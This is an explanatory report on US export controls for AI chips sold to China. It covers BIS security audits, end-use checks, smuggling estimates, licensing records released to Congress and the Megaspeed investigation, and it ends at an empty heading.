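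The test assumed that someone had already got in, so it didn't measure how hard that would be. But the assumption was realistic, because in July 2023 hackers based in China had broken into the department's email, including accounts belonging to the Secretary and BIS.

### The secrecy of licence records

The evaluators' most important finding for export licences was that a user of BIS's software for processing applications could open another office's files, although staff should be able to open only the records they need for their work. BIS managers explained that some investigations require broad access, but confirmed that the software couldn't restrict it. The Commerce OIG warned that anyone who took over one account could therefore read all of the sensitive trade data in the software.

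Licence files contain lists of remote users and the opinions of other departments. A foreign intelligence service could use them to find out which front companies BIS suspected and which it had missed. A competitor could learn who was buying chips, how many and at what price.

Broad access also makes leaks harder to investigate. If only four people can open a file and its contents appear in a newspaper, the OIG can interview all of them. But when everyone who uses the software can open the file, investigators have to rely on a record of who opened it, and the software may not keep one, or someone may have altered it.

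None of this shows that anyone stole real licence files. The evaluation found that BIS might not notice if someone did.

### Can auditors trust the files?

Weak security could also make licence records less reliable. Suppose Defense agrees to a sale on condition that the buyer doesn't rent out the chips, and a dishonest employee later deletes the condition from BIS's file. An auditor who read only that file would conclude that the buyer had kept to its licence, even if it had rented out the chips.

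The evaluators made unauthorised changes to BIS computers as part of their test, but they didn't report altering a licence record or finding one that somebody else had altered. They complained specifically that the licensing software let users read too much, which doesn't mean users could also rewrite any file.

The evaluation therefore doesn't overturn the audit of 76 approvals, because poorly protected records can still be accurate. The auditors had also tested the data in BIS's processing system electronically, interviewed officials who knew it well and judged it reliable enough for their purposes. Still, the weak security is a good reason for future auditors to compare BIS's files with copies kept elsewhere. Defense should have a copy of its own recommendation, and the exporter has to keep the licence. But an officer's note explaining why BIS doubled the quantity may exist only at BIS,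 so it would be much harder to detect if that note were missing or altered.

### Repairs

BIS accepted all 13 of the evaluation's recommendations, which called for better detection of intruders, detailed instructions for responding to them, stronger passwords and tighter limits on access. BIS managers said they had begun to correct the faulty settings, and they reminded staff how to store passwords safely. The Commerce Department OIG still listed all 13 recommendations as unimplemented at the end of March 2026, though BIS may have made progress on some.

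The rest of the department has similar problems. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) identifies cybersecurity as the department's most serious management challenge. Auditors rate the department's security each year on a scale from 1 to 5, on which 4 and 5 indicate a mature programme. In fiscal 2024, as in the year before, it scored 2 for identifying risks, protecting its systems, detecting attacks and responding to them, and 3 for recovering. Officials in the department's central technology office also reported a 35% staffing shortfall.

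BIS can fix some of the weaknesses easily, for example by giving every new account a different password. Limiting who can read licence files will probably be harder. The OIG recommended that BIS review every user's access and limit it to what each person's job requires, but BIS may have to modify or replace its licensing software first.

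## What checks after shipment show

A licence file records what a buyer promised to do with its chips, but BIS usually has to send someone to check whether the buyer kept that promise. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. In 2026 the OIG published two audits of them, the first covering goods that might reach Russia or Belarus and the second covering China and Hong Kong. In both, the auditors found that BIS often did not complete work it had begun.

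### How an end-use check works

A check begins when an export compliance specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries. Once a supervisor approves the check, the specialist tries to get the invoice, the shipping documents and a copy of any licence with its conditions. BIS can also check goods that needed no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

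An export control officer posted abroad usually makes the visit. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 of these officers and one analyst in 10 places, and two US-based agents travelled to other countries. BIS said it completed over 1,500 checks in 2023, its most in a single year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). If the 11 officers had made all of them, each would have averaged more than one every two working days.

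Axios (2025) reported that the administration asked that year for money to raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. In February 2026 David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said in testimony published by the Commerce Department that Congress had provided more money but resources were still "spread thin". According to Legis1, Kessler called the enforcement unit "overburdened" at a budget hearing that July and asked for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

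BIS must arrange each visit to a foreign company with the American embassy and the host government, which in China means the Ministry of Commerce. Nikakhtar, the former acting head of BIS, said the ministry had sometimes given officials only half a day for a check, Export Compliance Daily reported.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to penalise companies whose governments obstructed its checks. If 60 days passed without a check, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts trade with foreign parties whose legitimacy it couldn't confirm. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS also changed its rules to make a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It first used this ground against nine Russian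 companies, LexBlog reported. The policy can punish an honest company for its government's behaviour, but it gives the company a reason to press its government to allow the check.

The threat seems to have had some effect in China. Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in December 2022 that the ministry had become "more forthcoming", though he didn't know how long this would last, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS approved 238 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2023, up from 62 the year before. Approval doesn't guarantee a visit, though. In January 2024 an official said just over 130 checks had been completed in China since the policy change. Peters told Congress in 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for extended periods, Lokmat Times reported.

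After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist should record the result within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

| Rating | Meaning | What the specialist should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as BIS allowed | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, misuse or another breach | Put the parties on BIS's internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
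| Unverified | The officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or had disappeared | Put the parties on the watch list and consider nominating them for the Unverified List |

Licensing staff are meant to look harder at the next application from a company on the watch list. An investigative lead can develop into a criminal or administrative case.

### What an officer can see in a server room

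If a data centre bought 2,000 H200s and installed eight in each server, a visiting officer can count the 250 servers, compare their serial numbers with the exporter's records and ask about any that are missing. Officials can also question the people in charge, as they did at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

However, a dishonest buyer can prepare for the visit. Prosecutors allege that people who had diverted AI servers to China filled a warehouse with non-working replicas before a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move the serial number stickers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The inspection was a post-shipment verification in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege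 Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The charges are unproven, but they suggest that officers shouldn't rely on labels and should have at least some of the servers switched on to read the chips' identities electronically.

Software could help monitor chips between visits. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some AI cloud providers abroad to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for the Commerce Department to audit. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia also promised to check sites after delivery. The tool could reveal that chips had moved the day after an officer left, although BIS would be relying on Nvidia, which sells the chips.

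Neither a visit nor the tool can show BIS who is renting the chips. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Before BIS tightened its rules on data centres in November 2026, an officer might have been right to rate a site there favourable even if a company in Beijing used all of the site's computing power.

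### Checks on goods that might reach Russia

The first of the two audits, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), appeared on 4 May and covers fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS imposed strict controls on Russia and Belarus in February 2022 and refused licences for the riskiest goods. Its specialists therefore looked for shipments to other countries that might end up in Russia or Belarus. People have allegedly smuggled AI chips to China through third countries in much the same way, so the audit is relevant to chips too.

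BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in those two years, 676 of them mainly about Russia or Belarus. The auditors examined 157 of the 676: all 38 unfavourable checks, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 of the 544 favourable ones, chosen by judgement rather than at random. Their counts of missed follow-up are therefore complete for this group, but their figures on missing paperwork don't apply to all 676.

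The eight specialists had no common method for choosing which shipments to check. Most of those the auditors interviewed didn't know or didn't use BIS's main guidelines for identifying risky transactions. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back as far as five years. They searched millions of shipping records by hand. None made a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices, so nobody can tell which dangerous shipments they considered but didn't choose.

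Records of the visits were also incomplete. BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157 checks (71%). When the auditors asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of these, but they couldn't find any for seven, not even the trip report. Specialists sometimes left out photographs or emails when they sent a check for approval, so the supervisor had to trust the officer's summary. The ratings may still have been right, but BIS uses them to judge later licence applications, and a licensing officer who doubted one might have had no evidence to check.

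BIS also often acted on the results late or not at all. Specialists didn't open the required lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. They added the parties to the watch list on time in only 26 of the 94 unverified cases. BIS told the auditors this should take days, but it took at least two months in 53 cases, including 23 in which it took more than a year. In the other 15 cases, the parties weren't on the list at all. Specialists made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked about them.

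BIS put parties from only eight of the 94 unverified checks on the public Unverified List. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated parties from another 19 checks. In one of these cases, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong ignored the request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed this on staff turnover, and it blamed the delays to the watch list on the heavy workload from the Russia sanctions.

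The auditors also planned to examine how BIS prosecuted violators, but they dropped this part because BIS had closed only 7 of its 290 cases on Russia and Belarus, which was too few to judge.

The OIG had already found many of these problems in 2020, when it reported that specialists used different methods and that BIS couldn't adequately tell whether its checks met its own criteria. BIS agreed to write procedures. During the new audit, the auditors found that these procedures explained how to enter data but not how to choose a shipment to check.

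### The OIG's six recommendations

| Recommendation | BIS's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Write policies for choosing, documenting and closing checks | Agreed |
| 2. Train specialists and supervisors to follow them | Agreed |
| 3. Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools | Disagreed, because it was already working on such tools |
| 4. Choose shipments systematically, using warning signs and trend reports | Agreed |
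| 5. Make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check | Agreed |
| 6. Assess how many high-risk shipments BIS needs to check | Disagreed |

The OIG decided that BIS's work on automated tools met the purpose of the third recommendation and counted that recommendation as implemented. The OIG and BIS still disagreed about the sixth when the audit came out.

BIS argued that the right number of checks depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether officers can get access. It also feared that an "arbitrary number" would lead staff to rush their visits. The OIG replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. Congress had also just funded more officers, and the OIG thought this made it more important to work out how many checks they should make.

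The OIG has the better argument, since it asked for an assessment rather than a quota. BIS's worry is still reasonable. If an assessment showed that BIS needed 3,000 checks a year, Congress would probably treat that number as a target, and officers could meet it by spending less time at each site. But without an assessment, Congress can't judge whether 30 officers abroad would be too many or too few.

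BIS also objected to the OIG's statement that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items each year. It pointed out that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, pose little security risk. The objection is fair, and the share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks would be a more useful figure. To calculate it, BIS would first have to decide which shipments count as high-risk, which is much of the sixth recommendation.

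BIS cited the "non-favorable" results of almost 20% of its checks aimed at Russia and Belarus as evidence that the checks worked. But that figure combines 38 unfavourable results, about 6% of the total, with 94 unverified ones. Finding that a company has no office is useful, though when BIS can't get into a building, it may learn nothing about the company.

### Late and missing checks in China and Hong Kong

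The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published the second audit on 23 June 2026. It covers the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong from October 2019 to September 2024. The auditors found 99 of them still open in BIS's system.

| Status of the verification | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed | 543 |
| Never carried out | 23 |
| Overdue for closure, open for less than a year | 38 |
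| Overdue, open for one to two years | 30 |
| Overdue, open for two years or more | 8 |

Specialists are supposed to send a favourable result to their supervisor within 10 days of receiving it from the officer, and any other result within five. The OIG says officers had made "most" of the visits in the 76 overdue cases, which suggests they hadn't made all of them, so the number of missed visits may be a little higher than 23.

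Because of the delays, specialists failed to open investigative leads for five checks and failed to put Chinese parties on the watch list for 13 checks. BIS corrected these cases after the auditors raised them. It also marked the companies involved in the 23 missed visits for extra scrutiny before they receive more American goods.

BIS's managers didn't know about the backlog until the audit. Their case system can't send reminders, so a supervisor who wants to find late checks has to open each record. BIS told the auditors it planned to replace the system rather than add reminders to it.

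The OIG recommended that supervisors follow every verification from approval to closure and report the results to Peters. BIS agreed to both recommendations but rejected the conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce controls for China and Hong Kong, because the audit had examined only one part of its enforcement. The OIG answered that end-use checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers haven't diverted goods.

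BIS is right that this conclusion is too broad, because the audit didn't assess criminal cases, fines or the Entity List, and the OIG left how BIS chooses shipments in China for a possible later report. The narrower finding, that BIS wasn't monitoring its verifications effectively, is much harder to dispute. BIS also blamed the weaknesses on "the last administration", but the audit period began during Trump's first term.

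### Did BIS check any AI chips?

Readers of the two audits can't tell which goods were involved. The May audit doesn't list the goods in its sample. At BIS's request, the OIG blacked out the types of goods involved in the 23 missed visits in China and Hong Kong but left their value visible.

The goods in the 23 missed visits were worth $1,750,091 in total. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H200, costs about $25,000, judging by cases collected by the research group Epoch AI. Even if all the goods had been H100s, there would have been only about 70 of them. BIS may therefore have missed some AI chips, but not enough to fill a large AI data centre. The June audit gives no values for the other 619 verifications.

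Neither audit can include the H200s that BIS began to license under its January 2026 rule. Peters said on 24 February that Nvidia hadn't yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Officials first confirmed shipments in July, as The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reported.

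The OIG's criticism of how BIS chooses which shipments to check may matter less for H200s, because BIS expected so few applications under the January rule that it could try to visit every buyer. It would still have to make the visits, keep the evidence and act on the results.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had taken about 660,000 "H100-equivalents" to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total computing power. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, and a newer B200 chip counts as about two and a half. CBS News described the H100-equivalents as chips, but the range in actual chips is 211,000 to 1.09 million.

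The researchers calculated the figure in two ways. For the first, they collected indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving legitimate suppliers. The allegations totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this number to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The total depends heavily on the second adjustment, which uses the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total is 520,000. At a detection rate of 80% it would be about 160,000, and at 10% it would be 1.3 million. Epoch used roughly this range of rates, with 25% in the middle, partly because researchers have estimated similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though it's unclear how well those crimes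 resemble chip smuggling.

Epoch's second method starts with the black market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that don't pass through these sellers. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch adapted this method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) had found 132 listings for restricted chips in three Chinese online marketplaces, but warned that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable.

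The first method gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch combined them, which gave a narrower range than the second method's 230,000 to 2.3 million. The narrower range is less reassuring because the two methods share some cases and news reports. Two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged scheme with the replica servers, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. If prosecutors or reporters have badly overstated either, the first estimate should fall a lot.

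Trade statistics provide some further support. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they record goods that pass through a third country.

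BIS's checks look few even compared with the low end of Epoch's range for smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips. In fiscal 2024 BIS approved 174 verifications in China and Hong Kong, for goods of every kind. More visits there might not have found many of the chips, because smugglers don't tell exporters that the goods are going to China. BIS would have had a better chance of finding them if it had visited the declared buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

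### Why smuggling figures don't measure licence breaches

A company can smuggle chips without breaching a licence, because some sales don't require one. In 2024 an exporter generally didn't need a licence to sell H100s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. If the buyer then secretly shipped them to Shenzhen, it broke American law but didn't breach any licence conditions.

A buyer can also breach its licence without smuggling, for example if a cloud company in Shanghai legally imports 5,000 H200s and then rents them to a military laboratory. Epoch's estimate would not count such a breach. It also leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, and much of that renting was legal at the time.

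BIS's ratings can't show how often buyers break their licence conditions either, because specialists try to choose the most suspicious shipments to check. To estimate that rate, BIS would have to visit a random sample of buyers and examine their customer records as well as their servers. With so few officers, it has good reason to visit the suspicious buyers first.

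## What licensing records released to Congress show

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips there, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The committee calls this the most detailed disclosure in ECRA's history.

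### How a committee can publish licence data

BIS can't use ECRA's confidentiality rule to withhold licensing information from Congress. The chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision, according to the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. But members may not publish confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

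A minority member can read a licence but needs the majority's help to publish it. In December 2025, Meeks and Senator Warren asked Commerce for every H200 application for Chinese companies, and for each approved licence within 48 hours, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). By mid-March they had read the first licence. They said it highlighted the risks of the sales but couldn't give details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). The figures became public eight months later.

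The committee's press release credits Mast with the disclosure, but members voted for it, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Meeks supported the release.

The committee had used this power before. In 2021, under Democratic control, it granted a request from its top Republican, Michael McCaul, to publish six months of licences for suppliers to two blacklisted Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The 301 licences were worth almost $103 billion. But Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reported that 201 of them were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because of who was buying them. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported BIS's complaint that an "arbitrary snapshot" could politicise licensing.

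That complaint is weaker in 2026 because all the licences are for advanced AI chips. Commerce's response was also friendlier this time. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that a spokesperson called the disclosure evidence of the department's transparency with Congress.

A 2025 amendment to ECRA requires BIS to send Congress yearly reports on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving the Entity List and a separate list of military end users. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request all of this information. The reports don't have to cover companies that are only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

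### Who received approval

BIS's summary is dated 11 May 2026. It covers 21 approved applications for 879,868 chips, out of 3,444,160 requested, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS had thus approved 25.5% of the chips. (A subheading on Dhar's article gives 3.4 million as the number approved, but the article itself has it right.)

Most of the figures below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's approval for DiDi comes from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The table combines subsidiaries with their parent companies, and the last two rows are partly calculated by subtraction.

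| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance (social media) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing) | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (online video) | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
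| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Others | 283,088 | 0 | 283,088 |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 |

The totals for the two chipmakers are probably right. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* reports that The Washington Post counted nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips. That leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

Seven of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. This looks like a ceiling for each buyer and chipmaker, since some buyers wanted far more. J News Network reported that Alibaba had sought about 950,000 and that Nvidia applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 to Tencent. A ceiling would be a sensible way to limit China's total, but it would mean BIS didn't set these quantities by assessing each buyer's needs and risks.

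Nvidia's application for Tencent also casts doubt on Business Today's claim that BIS approved everything Tencent sought. Both reports could be true if Nvidia later replaced its application with a smaller one. In that case, the 3.4 million might include some demand twice.

It is also unclear what happened to the other 2.56 million chips. BIS may have refused some applications, returned others and still been considering the rest. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) claims that BIS rejected most of them and that it refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, gives no source for this, though the refusals would fit the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

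The approved chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and AMD's MI325X is faster.

The January rule also caps exports of a chip to China at half its shipments to American users. To use all its approvals, AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States, and Nvidia about 1.16 million H200s. The published figures don't include American shipments, so compliance with this cap would be a good thing for an auditor to check.

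### Approved but not shipped

BIS marked all the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India.

Exports then increased. Business Today reported that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. That was more than double the previous quarter's sales. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, it would amount to 96,000 chips, or about a sixth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia. The true number is probably lower, because H200s tend to cost more. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

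China's government caused much of the shortfall. According to Dhar, it approved few purchases because it was wary of the American arrangement and wanted to promote Chinese technology. So the low number of shipments isn't evidence that BIS's safeguards were strict.

Exporters often leave licences unused. Commerce said in 2021 that companies used only about half of them. The licences may still have years left to run, so the sales could resume if Beijing or Nvidia changes its policy, unless BIS revokes the licences.

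### Maginfra and New Matrix

Mast's most serious accusation concerns two Chinese companies, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies, which he called "fake companies" and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. Nvidia's applications listed them as companies that might install the chips in data centres, though some accounts describe them as buyers. An installer could also divert chips, because it may handle them before the buyer does.

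New York Times reporters found the offices of New Matrix and Maginfra empty. New Matrix was 17 months old and gave an address in a Beijing industrial park whose property managers had no record of the company, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix's owners had ties to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought the company might be a front for firms associated with the fund. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) says the New York Times also found that Maginfra shared staff and patents with Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server manufacturer.

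Accounts differ on whether BIS approved the two companies. Inquisitr quotes Mast as saying "If BIS approved the sale", while Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* says he stated that BIS did approve it. The Times reported that the administration had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers after a security review. The committee's records end before any chips had shipped, so they can't show whether either company received any.

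Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment, Inquisitr reported. According to *NYT*, The Insider's Russian summary of the investigation, BIS said that it carefully reviews all applications, and Nvidia said that its sales support American jobs. Nvidia also said that its shipments to China were legal and authorised by the government, but none of these replies explains the empty offices.

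An empty office doesn't prove that a company is fake, because a company can register one address and work at another. But BIS told exporters in May 2025 to treat empty offices and a minimal online presence as warning signs, according to RedState. BIS could have sent someone to visit New Matrix before approving it. An inspector general could find out whether BIS did, and what it knew about the company's owners.

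The committee said Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low" in every application. That includes Nvidia's application in April to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company that reporters have tied to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to New Century and won't. Because the companies' ratings were all the same, they can't help a licensing officer tell one buyer from another. BIS may have made its own assessments, but the public hasn't seen them.

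### Did BIS review the sales seriously?

McGuire, the former National Security Council official who doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the licences, called it "astonishing" that companies the Pentagon considers military received over 30% of the chips. His figure is correct if it refers to approvals, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 approved chips, or 31%.

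But only Tencent, whose share was 17%, was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew them, and listed them again in June, Business Today reported. So BIS didn't ignore a current listing for those three, though it had reason to know the Pentagon was worried about them.

The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon can buy and doesn't prohibit exports. But Defense reviews applications for these chips, and its recommendation on Tencent may be the most revealing document that the public hasn't seen. Either Defense objected and was overruled or persuaded to give way, or it accepted a sale of 150,000 AI chips to a company that it had itself labelled military.

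Other critics are concerned about how BIS vetted the companies. Liza Tobin, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, doubted that Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure companies followed the licence terms. In their letter to Lutnick, Senator Wyden and Representative Neal alleged a "profound lack of due diligence". They asked Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia's licences. The Senate Finance Committee published the letter a week before the licensing records came out.

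Some evidence points the other way. Nearly two months after Trump announced the sales, the departments were still discussing the applications and State wanted more safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *US security process delays Nvidia chip sales*. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one in four didn't look like approving everything "willy nilly". A BIS spokesperson said several agencies are consulted on licensing decisions.

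It seems clear that a review took place, but it may not have been a good one. A department can spend two months negotiating the terms of a sale without checking whether an installer exists. The approval rate is also weak evidence, because companies that expect BIS to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they need.

### The case for controlled sales

Trump argued that the H200 sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, Newsmax reported. On this view, every H200 that Alibaba buys is a sale lost to a Chinese chipmaker, which then has less money and experience to improve its chips. The United States can also keep its best chips at home, since the policy excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin models.

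Beijing's reluctance to approve purchases supports this argument somewhat, since it suggests that China's government also thought the H200 threatened its own industry. But that reluctance also meant that China bought few of the chips, so the policy can't have reduced demand for Chinese chips by much.

The opposing argument is that China can't yet make enough good chips, so H200s would add to its computing power rather than replace Chinese products. Warren said the sales risked "turbo-charging" China's pursuit of technological and military dominance. She and Meeks asked Commerce for its assessment of how good China's best chips were and how many China could make. They were right to ask for this, because the sales do the most harm if China would otherwise go without the computing power. The approval figures can't settle the question without that assessment.

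### What Congress and GAO can obtain

GAO's December 2024 review of the chip rules came before any of these licences. In June 2025 it made a more relevant recommendation, that BIS consult other departments before removing licence conditions they had agreed on. The published records don't give the conditions, so they don't show whether BIS kept the safeguards State wanted. GAO could compare BIS's files with State's to find out, but Commerce's OIG has no right to audit State.

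| | Congressional committee | GAO | Commerce's OIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's licence files | Yes, if the chairman or senior minority member asks | Yes | Yes |
| Other departments' own files | Can subpoena them | Yes, and can sue for access | Can ask for them |
| Nvidia's records | Can subpoena them | Usually only if Nvidia agrees | Can subpoena them |
| Unwilling witnesses | Can compel testimony | Can't compel testimony | Can't compel testimony, but Commerce staff risk their jobs |
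| Naming buyers publicly | If the full committee votes for it | Generally not | Generally needs the Secretary's permission |
| Suspected crimes | Can refer them to prosecutors | Can refer them to prosecutors | Has its own criminal investigators |

A congressional committee has broader powers than GAO or the OIG, but its members choose what to request and publish, and they have political reasons to prefer striking numbers. A former Trump administration official said that the 2021 release seemed designed to mislead people and "generate headlines". GAO and the OIG follow published standards and give the agency a chance to correct their drafts. They are also more likely to read the routine files that show whether BIS treated similar buyers alike.

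Congress can also change the law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 to advance Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of AI chips to China. To use that power, members would need to see the applications before BIS issued the licences. Meeks and Warren had asked in December 2025 to be briefed before any approvals.

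## Insiders' accounts of political and commercial influence

The licensing records that the House committee released show what BIS approved, but not whether anyone pressured its officials. Most claims of such pressure come from current and former officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They allege that Commerce's leaders held back investigations of chip smuggling, sometimes after hearing from Nvidia. Commerce denies it. The most detailed accounts concern Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

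### The Megaspeed case, date by date

Commerce and Justice gave the official account in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Much of the other information comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Hindustan Times published as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Official statement |
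| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean police check the site and interview the chief executive, Alice Huang | Official statement |
| Late summer 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, calls Under Secretary Kessler about Singapore's detention of Alice Huang | Unnamed sources |
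| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators and asks for a meeting | Unnamed sources, including a Commerce official; the emails aren't public |
| Following weeks | BIS staff have to clear their contacts with Nvidia through Kessler | Unnamed sources |
| Late 2025 | Justice asks BIS to pause its work | Unnamed sources; the official statement confirms only that Justice took the lead |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their account | Official statement |
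| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule that puts Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List | Document |
| Early December 2026 | The criminal investigation remains open, with Nvidia as a witness | Unnamed sources; the Attorney General says Nvidia isn't a target |

Alice Huang's alleged links to Chinese intelligence made the case more urgent, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), has acknowledged a personal relationship with her. The New York Times reported that the American government had concluded she was a spy, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk. China denies that she was a spy.

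By early December prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and a separate server case, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reported that some of the subpoenas were months old and that the investigations could still end without charges. Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Secretary Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee.

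### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

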